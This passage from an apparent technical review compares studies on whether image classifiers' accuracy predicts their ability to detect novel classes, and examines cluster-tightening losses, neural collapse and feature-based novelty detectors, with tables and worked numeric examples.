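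### Evidence from smaller networks

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that detection of pictures from other datasets improves with accuracy when the known classes come from small datasets and worsens with it when they come from large ones. This may be the same reversal, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only three training methods: ordinary training, ARPL+CS and outlier exposure. The last two are designed to change how a network responds to unfamiliar pictures, so the three differ in more than accuracy. Unsuitable outliers also hurt outlier exposure at large scale.

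The claim that higher accuracy helps detection doesn't hold in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results. The plain classifier was the most accurate of the three methods but had the lowest average AUROC with the maximum logit, 94.4%. ARPL+CS had the lowest accuracy, 91.02%, but a higher AUROC, 95.1%. When the researchers trained ARPL+CS on a different schedule, its accuracy rose to 92.99% but its AUROC fell to 90.2%.

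The paper's Mixup experiment is a clearer counterexample because it compares ordinary training with and without Mixup. Adding Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.45% to 95.81%, but average AUROC with the maximum logit fell from 94.38% to 86.57%. The table compares this drop with results on the four open-set problems, where the novel classes usually come from the same or a similar collection. All figures are averages over five runs.

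| Score | Other datasets, plain | Other datasets, Mixup | Open-set classes, plain | Open-set classes, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Maximum logit | 94.4% | 86.6% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 94.5% | 83.5% | 90.3% | 90.6% |

The paper concludes that Mixup harms both kinds of detection, but the open-set scores rose slightly. Accuracy also rose slightly on each of the four open-set problems. Results with Mixup can therefore support or contradict the original correlation between accuracy and detection, depending on the novel pictures used.

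Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, found a similar split. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with Mixup, and with affine changes such as rotating and shifting the images. The last four columns give FPR95.

| Training | Accuracy | House numbers, maximum logit | House numbers, MSP | CIFAR-100, maximum logit | CIFAR-100, MSP |
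|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 83.6% | 83.8% | 84.3% | 77.1% | 82.4% |
| Mixup | 89.4% | 92.3% | 64.0% | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Affine changes | 94.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 52.7% | 64.3% |

Mixup made the maximum logit worse at rejecting house numbers but better at rejecting CIFAR-100 images, and it improved MSP on both. Affine transformations raised accuracy further and improved both scores on both datasets. A study that tried only affine transformations would have found that accuracy and detection rise together.

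### Differences that accuracy doesn't register

Detection can vary a great deal even when accuracy hardly changes. Szyc and colleagues trained the same ResNet several times with different random seeds, which set its starting weights and the order of the training pictures. Accuracy averaged 92.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. With house numbers as the novel pictures, KNN's FPR95 averaged 80.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points, and its best and worst runs were 47 points apart. KNN's rank among seven detectors ranged from second to seventh.

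When Szyc and colleagues kept one network and drew different samples of house numbers, the standard deviation was below half a point, so the novel pictures did not cause the variation across seeds. The maximum logit's standard deviation across seeds was 3.0 points for house numbers and 1.5 for CIFAR-100, much lower than KNN's.

A single run per recipe can therefore give a misleading ranking, especially when the novel pictures look very different from the known ones. The ImageNet study's 56 networks appear to be one trained copy per recipe, so luck may explain part of the difference between two recipes there too. It's unclear how much, since the random seed may matter less for a network trained on far more pictures.

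Accuracy also doesn't help much in comparing systems when it is close to 100%. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026) compared two networks that identify cattle from photographs of their muzzles. When tested only on known animals, the networks named 99.53% and 99.86% correctly. The researchers then set the acceptance threshold so that only one in a thousand photographs of unknown animals would pass. At that threshold, the first network accepted and correctly named 93.6% of known animals, and the second 96.1%.

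The more accurate network was also the better detector here, but the accuracy difference of a third of a point was too small to predict that reliably. The more accurate network was also worse at keeping to a target acceptance rate. BC and colleagues chose thresholds on one group of unknown animals, aiming to accept 1%, and tested them on another group. The more accurate network accepted 2.44% of the second group, while the other accepted 1.03%.

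### What has a pretrained network already seen?

Networks with large-scale pretraining are often more accurate, but a class that is absent from the classifier's label set can still appear many times in the pretraining data. A network that learned to recognize viceroy butterflies before engineers trained it on a list without viceroys may already have features that distinguish them from monarchs. Its success at detecting viceroys as novel doesn't show how it would respond to a species it has never seen. This overlap affects the studies by Vaze and colleagues and by Galil and colleagues.

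Krumpl and colleagues avoided pretraining overlap by using only networks trained on ImageNet's known classes. These included four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting novel pictures. Distance-based detectors again held up better than those that reshape the features. Four networks are too few for a firm conclusion about transformers, but the result suggests that pretraining overlap may explain some of the strong results of other transformers.

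The overlap is harder to rule out with CLIP, a model that learned from a huge set of captioned web pictures. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested CLIP unchanged, with only a new last layer trained, and with the network retrained. Only the second version fitted the trend of the other training methods. The paper also tried outlier exposure on CLIP, using 15 million web photographs from its pretraining data as the outliers. Detection showed no clear relation to how closely the outliers resembled the novel test pictures, perhaps because training CLIP to treat these photographs as outliers damaged the features it had learned from them.

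Contaminated test data can make a network look worse than it is. In an early version of the cattle experiment, some of the "unknown" animals had been in the training data, and some animals were filed under two names. At the strictest threshold, which lets through just one in a thousand unknown photographs, the measured detection rate was 23.8%, with a standard deviation of 20.9 points. That threshold depends on the one or two unknown photographs that score highest. If one of them shows a known animal filed under a second name, the threshold rises so far that the system rejects many known animals.

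### Reconciling the correlations

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study varied.

| Study | Main differences between networks | Accuracy and detection |
|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues | Known classes, network size, length and quality of training | Rise together |
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | Wrong training labels, network design, known classes | Usually rise together |
| Galil and colleagues | Design and training of 525 ImageNet classifiers | Rise together, less clearly at the top |
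| *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* | Three training methods | Reported to rise on small datasets and fall on large ones |
| Krumpl and colleagues | Training recipe for one design | Rise to 76.19%, then fall slightly |

The range of accuracy explains part of the pattern. Wrong labels and adversarial training produce weak classifiers, and making them more accurate usually improves detection too. The choice of detector explains another part, because early studies relied heavily on MSP, which improves directly with accuracy.

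The accuracy range and the choice of detector don't fully explain when detection stops improving. In Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiments, detection kept improving as better training raised accuracy by about 20 points. The source of the extra accuracy seems to matter more than its level. Training methods that alter images but keep their labels, such as AugMix and affine transformations, often helped both tasks. Methods that blend labels, such as Mixup and CutMix, did the most harm to scores based on the size of the logits.

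Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, support the view that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They described each network by the arrangement of its features, including how tightly each class gathers (an extreme form is known as neural collapse). This arrangement was related to which detectors did well, even after they controlled for performance on known classes. They then used it to shortlist detectors for networks of a new design, without any novel pictures. If an engineer uses the best detector on the shortlist, which would still take some testing to find, the average shortfall from the best possible choice is 55% to 80% smaller than if they always use the best single detector.

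Label blending also can't fully explain why some training recipes harm detection. Supervised contrastive learning pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart without needing blended labels. In the ImageNet study, it raised accuracy to 77.37%, but its average AUROC of 79.0% was among the lowest of the networks above the baseline.

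## Can tighter class clusters improve both tasks?

Tighter class clusters can improve both tasks, but by less than the early papers suggest. Losses that tighten clusters usually leave closed-set accuracy about the same or raise it by about one percentage point. They often improve novelty detection by more, though much of that gain disappears when the baseline is a well-trained ordinary classifier with a good post-hoc novelty score.

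### Why ordinary training leaves clusters loose

Softmax gives the logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) the same probabilities, so they have the same cross-entropy loss even though they are 17.3 apart, and nothing in the training brings them together. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is a problem for detectors that measure the distance to a class centre, because they rely on clusters that cross-entropy doesn't guarantee. In the paper's example, a network trained on trains, buses and bicycles formed wide, crowded clusters that were hard to tell from the features of bears and possums, which weren't in the training data.

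Two members of one class can be further apart than members of different classes. *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports this in a digit network with only two features, which still classified 99.08% of test digits correctly. A straight line can separate two long, thin clusters that lie side by side, so a classifier can be accurate without making its clusters compact.

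Compactness is how closely the features of one class cluster around their centre, and dispersion is how far apart the centres of different classes are. An example shows how both could help.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose a network has a single feature. Class A is centred at 0 and class B at 4, and both follow a normal distribution. The network assigns each input to the class with the nearer centre. The system accepts an input as known if it falls in the middle 95% of either class.

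| Standard deviation | Share of each class beyond the midpoint | Accepted as A | Accepted as B | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | −1.96 to 1.96 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | −0.98 to 0.98 | 3.02 to 4.98 | 2.04 |

Halving the standard deviation almost eliminates classification errors and also leaves a gap between the two classes where the system can reject pictures. If novel pictures are spread evenly between the two centres, the share that the system rejects rises from 2% to 51%.

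Greater dispersion has the same effect here. If the standard deviation stays at 1 and class B moves to 8, the error rate is again 0.003%, and the gap runs from 1.96 to 6.04. This is the second row of the table at twice the scale. Only the ratio of distance to spread matters, so a loss that only enlarges all the features doesn't help.

The benefit also depends on where training moves the novel pictures. Suppose training halves the distance from every picture, known or novel, to its nearest centre. A class A picture at 3, which the network mislabels, moves to 3.5 and stays mislabelled. A novel picture at 1 moves to 0.5. The acceptance limit also halves, from 1.96 to 0.98, so the system accepts the same pictures as before. The clusters are twice as tight, but neither task has improved. Tightening helps only if it moves known test pictures closer to their centres than it moves novel ones.

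Real networks fall between these two cases. Miller and colleagues measured how much known and novel pictures overlap in their distance from the nearest centre, on a scale where 1 means the two distributions are identical. Training for tight clusters lowered the overlap from 0.946 to 0.868 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.984 to 0.913 on TinyImageNet, so most of it remained.

### Pulling features towards a centre

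Centre loss, which Wen and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2016, adds a penalty to cross-entropy:

L = −log p_y + (λ/2) · ‖x − c_y‖²

Here x is the feature vector, c_y is the centre of the correct class, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a class A picture at 1.5, the penalty has a gradient of 1.5λ, so a training step moves the feature towards 0. The pull is stronger for pictures further from the centre. After each batch, the centre also moves part of the way towards the average of its class's features, as *Boosting Standard Classification Architectures Through a Ranking Regularizer* (2019) describes.

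The penalty by itself would be lowest if every picture of every class had the same features. Cross-entropy prevents this, but centre loss itself has no term that pushes the centres apart. *Contrastive-center loss for deep neural networks* (2017) identifies this as the main weakness of centre loss.

The ii-loss, from Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, includes both aims and can replace cross-entropy altogether:

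L = (average squared distance from each feature to its class mean) − (squared distance between the two closest class means)

At each step, the network computes the features of a batch, then the class means and the two parts of the loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Of the distances between class means, the loss includes only the smallest, because two classes that are already far apart could dominate an average over all pairs.

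In the one-dimensional example, halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ii-loss from 1 − 16 = −15 to 0.25 − 16 = −15.75. But multiplying every feature by 10 lowers the loss from −15 to −1,500 without helping either task. Hassen and Chan avoid this with batch normalization, which keeps each feature's mean and variance steady. Without it, the distance between the class means kept growing during training.

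### Learned prototypes and fixed anchors

In prototype learning, Yang and colleagues replace the usual last layer with one or more learned points, called prototypes, for each class. With one prototype m_k per class, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(−γ‖x − m_k‖²) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

where γ sets how sharply probability falls with distance. One might expect cross-entropy on these probabilities to produce compact clusters, but it doesn't. With prototypes at 0 and 4, a class A picture at 0 has squared distances of 0 and 16. At −10 they are 100 and 196, so the difference between them grows from 16 to 96 and the loss falls, even though the picture is now far from its own prototype.

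Yang and colleagues therefore add a prototype loss, λ‖x − m_y‖². For a class A picture at −1.5, the classification loss is almost zero and has little effect. The prototype loss has a gradient of −3λ, so the next step moves the feature back towards 0 and the prototype slightly towards the picture.

Miller and colleagues fix the centres before training instead of learning them. In class anchor clustering, the anchor of class k is a set of logits with 10 in position k and 0 everywhere else, which puts every pair of anchors 14.1 apart. If d_k is the distance to anchor k, the loss is

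L = log(1 + sum over wrong classes j of exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ · d_y

with λ = 0.1. Suppose there are two classes and a picture of the first has logits (7, 4). It is 5 away from its own anchor, (10, 0), and 9.2 away from the other, (0, 10). The first term of the loss is only 0.015, because the picture is already much nearer to the right anchor, but the second is 0.5. Training therefore continues to pull the picture in, by raising the first logit and lowering the second. The network can't reduce the loss by enlarging the scale, as the anchors don't move.

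The novelty score can make a very distant picture look more familiar than a typical known one. For each class, the system multiplies the distance to the anchor by one minus a probability based on the distances, and it rejects the picture if the smallest product is too high. The picture at (7, 4) scores 0.07. A picture with logits (30, 0) is 20 away from the nearest anchor, but it scores only 0.0002 because it is so much further from the other anchor.

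### Reciprocal points

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, object that prototypes represent only the known classes and may settle where the features of novel pictures also fall. Their method, ARPL, represents each class by what it is not. In a simplified form that leaves out a term for the angle between vectors, the loss is

L = −log p_y + λ · max(0, ‖x − r_y‖² − R)

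where r_k is the reciprocal point of class k, R is a limit, and p_k grows with the distance from r_k.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the reciprocal points are 3 for class A and 1 for class B. A picture of class A at 0.5 has squared distances of 6.25 and 0.25 from these points, so the network assigns it to A, the class whose reciprocal point is further away. A training step on the first term moves the picture further left. If R is 9, the penalty begins once the picture passes 0, which stops it from drifting away. A picture at 2 is close to both reciprocal points and scores low for both classes.

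With many classes and features, the known classes end up around the edge of a bounded region, and novel pictures fall mostly inside it. Chen and colleagues argue that novel pictures tend to lie in the middle because they activate few features.

### Features on a sphere

Another way to fix the scale is to give every feature vector a length of 1, which places all pictures on the surface of a sphere. Only the angles between them then matter. Supervised contrastive learning uses this arrangement and compares pictures directly. Cappio Borlino, Bucci and Tommasi (2022), in *Contrastive Learning for Cross-Domain Open World Recognition*, apply it to robots that must learn new objects and reject unfamiliar ones. The loss for one picture is the average, over the other pictures i of its class in the batch, of

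−log [exp(s_i/τ) / sum over all other pictures n of exp(s_n/τ)]

where s is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences count. Take a batch with one other picture of the same class, at a cosine of 0.8, and one of a different class, at 0.6. With τ = 0.1, the same-class picture gets 88% of the total and the loss is 0.13. A training step raises the first cosine and lowers the second.

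Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called CIDER in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* It compares pictures with class centres instead of with one another, and it has a separate loss for each aim:

- Compactness loss: cross-entropy, with the cosine between the picture and each class centre, divided by τ, as the logits
- Dispersion loss: the average over classes i of log[average over other classes j of exp(μ_i · μ_j/τ)], where μ_i is the centre of class i

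The total loss is the dispersion loss plus twice the compactness loss. Each training step computes the network's features for two altered copies of every picture, scales them to length 1, and shifts each class centre towards the new features of its class. It then updates the network's weights to lower the total loss.

Suppose two class centres are 60° apart and τ is 0.1. A picture 20° from its own centre and 40° from the other has a compactness loss of 0.16, which would fall to 0.007 if the picture moved to its own centre. The dispersion loss is 5 with the centres 60° apart and would be 0 if they were 90° apart. The centres are running averages of the features, so the network can separate them only by moving the pictures' features.

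### Accuracy beside detection

Few of the early papers report both classification accuracy and novelty detection for the same network. The table compares ordinary cross-entropy training (CE) with training for tighter class clusters. It includes a comparison from *Deep Compact Polyhedral Conic Classifier for Open and Closed Set Recognition* (Cevikalp, Uzun and colleagues, 2021) and a later test of prototype learning by Cheng and colleagues.

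| Method and study | Known classes and network | Accuracy, CE | Accuracy, clusters | AUROC, CE | AUROC, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss, Cevikalp and colleagues | CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-50 | 81.9% | 82.2% | not given | not given |
| ii-loss, Hassen and Chan | Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 99.4% | 99.3% | 92.8% | 95.9% |
| Class anchor clustering, Miller and colleagues | 20 TinyImageNet classes, small convolutional network | bar chart only | bar chart only | 57.7% | 76.0% |
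| Prototype learning, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.5% | 92.6% | not given | not given |
| Prototype learning, Cheng and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| CIDER, Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 74.6% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 87.7% |

None of these methods lowered accuracy by more than about a tenth of a point. The gains are also small, and the largest, in the test by Cheng and colleagues, may come partly from a difference in batch size. Over ten runs on digits, Hassen and Chan averaged 99.40% accuracy with the ii-loss and cross-entropy combined and 99.42% with cross-entropy alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a small collection of Android malware, the ii-loss scored 92.7% and cross-entropy 93.1%, which was also not a significant difference.

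Compact clusters may help accuracy more when labelled pictures are scarce. Using only 3% of the usual training digits, Yang and colleagues report an average accuracy over five runs of 94.9% for prototype learning and 50.8% for an ordinary network. But poor training may explain much of the difference, because the ordinary network's accuracy varied by 17 points between runs and its average is surprisingly low for a network trained on about 1,800 labelled digits.

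The detection gains look much larger, but most of them should be partly discounted. Hassen and Chan measured detection over 30 runs in networks trained on six of the ten digits, whereas the accuracies come from separate networks trained on all ten. They also scored the cross-entropy network by the distance to the nearest class mean, which its training didn't optimize. Vaze and colleagues' plain classifier, with the maximum logit as its score, reached 99.3% in a similar test. On malware, the ii-loss raised AUROC from 91.4% to 93.9% for Windows programs and from 77.6% to 85.6% for Android apps, but the baseline used the same distance score there too.

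The 57.7% for cross-entropy on TinyImageNet came from the weak 30-epoch training described earlier. With better training, Vaze and colleagues' plain classifier reached 83.0%, compared with 76.0% for class anchor clustering. On six classes of CIFAR-10, the plain classifier reached 93.6%, compared with 80.1% for class anchor clustering, averaged over five splits. Class anchor clustering did not receive the same improved training in these comparisons, so it might have gained as well. Better training also eliminated the lead of ARPL+CS, whose effect on accuracy varied widely between datasets.

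Yang and colleagues tested rejection only with handwritten digits as the known classes and CIFAR-10 photographs as the novel ones. A threshold on the distance to the nearest prototype accepted 99.2% of the digits and rejected 99.99% of the photographs. The ordinary classifier rejected 25% of the photographs at about the same acceptance rate. Digits and photographs look so different that this result is weak evidence about rejecting novel classes that resemble the known ones.

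CIDER's detection result is more convincing because its AUROC averaged 87.6% over three trained networks, with a standard deviation of one point. But Ming and colleagues trained CIDER for 500 epochs and the ordinary classifier for 200. Using energy as the score also raised the ordinary classifier's AUROC from 75.3% to 82.6%, which reduces CIDER's lead from twelve points to five.

### Compactness or dispersion?

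Miller and colleagues tested the two terms of their loss separately and together. The first term makes an image nearer to its own class's anchor than to the others, and the second reduces its distance to its own anchor. Averaged over their six benchmarks, AUROC was 82.1% with the first term alone, 83.1% with the second alone and 87.3% with both. These results don't cleanly separate the effect of compactness from that of dispersion, because the anchors are far apart in every version. Centre loss with the same fixed anchors averaged 86.6%, almost as high as the full method.

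Fixing the class centres instead of learning them had a modest effect of its own. On the object photographs, it raised AUROC by an average of 2.2 points for centre loss and 0.85 points for class anchor clustering. Miller and colleagues suggest that learned centres do worse because pictures within these classes vary so much that each batch gives only a noisy estimate of where the centre should be.

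Cevikalp and colleagues tested compactness more clearly. In their classifier, each class has a kite-shaped acceptance region, and one term of the loss shrinks it. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the 20 object categories in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. They measured mean average precision, or how well each classifier ranks pictures of its category above the rest. Adding the shrinking term raised it from 78.8% to 82.5%, compared with 75.0% for an ordinary network and 80.5% for one trained with centre loss. The pictures each classifier had to reject came from categories that were also present in training, so the test shows that compactness helps recognize a class, but not whether it helps detect novel ones.

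Cheng and colleagues trained prototype networks with and without the prototype loss, which directly rewards compactness. Adding this loss raised the AUROC for detecting novel classes from 93.8% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2% to 80.9% on CIFAR-100. They don't report classification accuracy for this comparison.

Ming and colleagues argue that dispersion matters most for detection. They trained CIDER on CIFAR-100 with each of its losses alone and with both.

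| Loss | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | LSUN | Places365 | iSUN | Textures | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 75.2% | 85.7% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 91.3% |
| Dispersion only | 2.0% | 54.1% | 69.8% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| Both | 75.4% | 87.7% | 96.3% | 73.4% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 95.2% |

The dispersion loss fails on its own because it separates the class centres without requiring pictures to gather around them. Adding it to the compactness loss hardly changes accuracy and raises the average AUROC by two points, but that whole gain comes from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. If LSUN is excluded, adding dispersion slightly lowers the average, from 85.7% to 85.5%, because the drops on Places365 and iSUN outweigh the gains on textures and house numbers. The compactness loss already produces some dispersion by pushing pictures away from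 the wrong centres, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding more.

Ming and colleagues also measured the clusters on CIFAR-10. The fourth column of the next table shows how much further, on average, novel pictures were from the nearest centre than known ones. The last column gives the average AUROC over five collections of novel pictures. The score is energy for cross-entropy and KNN for the other two.

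| Training | Angle between centres | Angle from picture to centre | Extra angle for novel pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° | 93.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° | 97.2% |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° | 97.3% |

Both kinds of training made the clusters only slightly more compact than cross-entropy did, but spread the centres much further apart. CIDER's average angle between centres, 87.5°, is fairly close to 96.4°, the maximum possible for ten centres.

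The wider spacing did little to improve detection, though. The extra angle for novel pictures was 42% larger with CIDER than with supervised contrastive learning, but AUROC was almost the same. When the novel pictures were textures, the extra angle grew from 33.5° to 39.6°, yet the share of textures that the system wrongly accepted rose from 10.1% to 12.3%. If a novel picture is already far from the known classes, moving it even further away raises the average angle but changes neither AUROC nor FPR95.

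The average distance over all pairs of centres can also be large even when two classes nearly coincide. If three centres lie at 0, 1 and 20 on a line, their average distance is 13.3, although the first two, which could be similar sparrow species, are only 1 apart. Cappio Borlino and colleagues instead average the distance from each centre to its nearest neighbour, and continue training until this average is more than twice the average distance from a picture to its own centre. They reason that otherwise neighbouring clusters overlap and leave no room for unknown objects.

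Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a useful gap. In the one-dimensional example with a standard deviation of 1, the average distance to the centre is 0.8, so the centres must be at least 1.6 apart. They are 4 apart, but accepting 95% of each class still leaves a gap of only 0.08.

### Against a good score for an ordinary network

Cheng and colleagues' experiments are the fairest test of whether training for clusters is worthwhile, because they compare it with several post-hoc detectors applied to an ordinary network of the same design. The prototype networks in the table were trained with the hybrid loss described earlier, including its pull towards the prototypes. AUROC is averaged over six other image collections.

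| Known classes and network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, prototypes | AUROC, ordinary with MSP | AUROC, ordinary with KNN | AUROC, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.7% | 96.0% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 78.6% | 76.6% | 80.4% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 79.7% | 79.8% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

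The prototype networks improved detection by about three to five points over MSP, and their accuracy was never lower. They were slightly better than KNN on ResNet-18 and the same or slightly worse on WideResNet, which has about three times as many weights. ReAct, another post-hoc detector, reached 84.1% on the WideResNet for CIFAR-100, well above the prototypes, but only 82.8% on the one for CIFAR-10, far below MSP. Engineers would therefore have had to test ReAct before relying on it.

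The prototype network still has a practical advantage over KNN because it needs only one centre per class, while KNN has to store the features of many training pictures and search them for every new one. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, however, the prototype network's score separated correct from incorrect labels less well than MSP did on the ordinary network, with an AUROC of 85.4% compared with 87.8%.

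The more recent results, described earlier, are mixed. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported that their system, which included contrastive learning, was more accurate than an ordinary classifier. But contrastive learning made detection much worse in Krumpl and colleagues' 2026 comparison on ImageNet.

The choice of detectors may explain part of the difference between that result and the results on CIFAR. Ming and colleagues scored contrastive networks by distance, while Krumpl and colleagues averaged over 21 detectors, many of which rely on the size of logits or features. Contrastive training scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the loss, so the loss does not directly make features longer for known pictures than for novel ones. Engineers who train a network for tight clusters should therefore test a distance-based score before keeping the one they used with the ordinary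 classifier.

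## Can class clusters become too tight?

Class clusters can become too tight, although the harm measured so far is modest. Compact clusters in a network's last layers usually help it detect novel classes that look very different from the known ones. When novel classes resemble known ones, compact clusters can help or hurt detection, depending on which details the network discards to form them.

### Neural collapse

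Ordinary training also tightens clusters if it goes on long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image collections. They continued long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. The cross-entropy loss is still above zero at that stage, so the weights keep changing. The researchers call what happens next neural collapse:

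- The features of each class converge on the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all features, become equally long and spread out as far as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
- The network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Accuracy on test pictures tended to improve during this phase, but more collapse doesn't reliably come with better accuracy. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test pictures. It also describes several settings in which more collapse in training was associated with worse test results.

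Researchers usually track the first property with a ratio of two kinds of variation:

NC1 = trace(Σ_W · Σ_B†) / C

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which skips directions with no variation. In effect, NC1 divides within-class variance by between-class variance in each direction along which the class means differ, sums the results, and divides by the number of classes. A value of 0 means complete collapse.

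Suppose a network has a single feature, with two pictures of class A at −1 and 1 and two of class B at 3 and 5. The class means are 0 and 4, and the overall mean is 2. The within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 4, so NC1 is (1/4)/2, or 0.125. If training moves the pictures to −0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 4.5, NC1 falls to 0.031. Multiplying all the feature values by ten does not change NC1.

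NC1 measures variation only along the directions in which the class means differ, and C means can differ along at most C − 1 directions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with ten classes NC1 leaves out 503 directions, and a novel class may differ from the known ones along any of them.

### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, a network gives novel inputs the same features as known ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a reason detectors based on distance or density can fail. Neural collapse concerns only known pictures, so it can occur without feature collapse. If a feature is 0 for every picture of class A and 4 for every picture of class B, NC1 is 0. A novel picture with a value of 2 is then easy to reject, but no score based on this feature can reject a novel picture with a value of 0 without also rejecting every picture of class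 A.

Whether neural collapse leads to feature collapse depends on what varies within the known classes. Photographs of one bird species differ in pose and lighting, and a network can discard those differences and still respond to an unfamiliar bill. But suppose two known species differ in bill shape, while breast colour varies within both and doesn't help tell them apart. Complete collapse removes colour from the features. A novel species with the first one's bill and a very unusual breast colour may then get the same features as the first species. Losing colour doesn't change closed-set accuracy, so testing on known species won't reveal the problem.

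### Using collapse to detect novelty

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, observed that, as training continues, the average feature vector of novel pictures becomes nearly perpendicular to the mean of each known class. Their detector finds the few directions along which the known training features vary most, and measures how much of a picture's feature vector lies in them:

NECO(x) = ‖P h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

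Here h(x) is the feature vector and P projects it onto those directions. If known features lie along the first of two directions, a known picture with features (5, 0.5) scores 0.995 and a novel one with features (3, 4) scores 0.6. For vision transformers, NECO also multiplies the score by the maximum logit. NECO is applied after training, so it doesn't change closed-set accuracy. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18.

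| Known classes | Novel pictures | MSP | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 92.1% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.3% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 70.3% |

NECO is much better than MSP at rejecting house numbers but falls five points behind it in the last row, where the novel pictures resemble the known ones. NuSA and ViM, two older scores that also measure activity outside the directions the classifier uses, show the same reversal. Novel photographs of animals and vehicles probably activate many of the same directions as known ones. The theorem behind NECO doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the average of the novel features, not each picture's features. A vision transformer did better with NECO than with MSP on the same test (95.2% against 92.1%), but its pre-training on ImageNet-21k had probably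 included the "novel" classes.

L2 normalization, which divides each feature vector by its length, is a simple way to encourage collapse. *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) connected this normalization with better detection. Later papers disagree about what this work found. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse helps, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that normalization partly repairs the damage. The title of the 2022 paper fits the first reading better. Haas, Yolland and Rabus followed up with *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), which emphasizes speed and reports competitive detection with a ResNet-18 after only 60 epochs.

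### Loose features early, tight features late

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to get the benefits of both loose and tight clusters by putting them in different layers. The first part of their network, the encoder, trains with an extra loss that keeps features spread out:

L = cross-entropy − α · average of log(distance to the nearest other picture in the batch)

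Before weighting by α, two pictures contribute 2.3 to the second term if their features are 0.1 apart and 0.7 if they are 0.5 apart. A two-layer "projector" follows the encoder. The researchers fix the projector's weights in a symmetric pattern to encourage collapse, and they apply L2 normalization to its output. The classifier uses the projector's features.

With a VGG17 network and 100 ImageNet classes as the known ones, the projector's features gave an accuracy of 87.4% and an average FPR95 of 65.1% over eight collections of novel images. The encoder's looser features gave an accuracy of 84.5% and an average FPR95 of 87.6%. But when the researchers trained new classifiers to name the classes in the novel collections, the error rate was 41.9% with the encoder's features and 66.4% with the projector's. The projector's tighter features separated novel classes from known ones better, but they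 had lost much of what distinguishes novel classes from one another.

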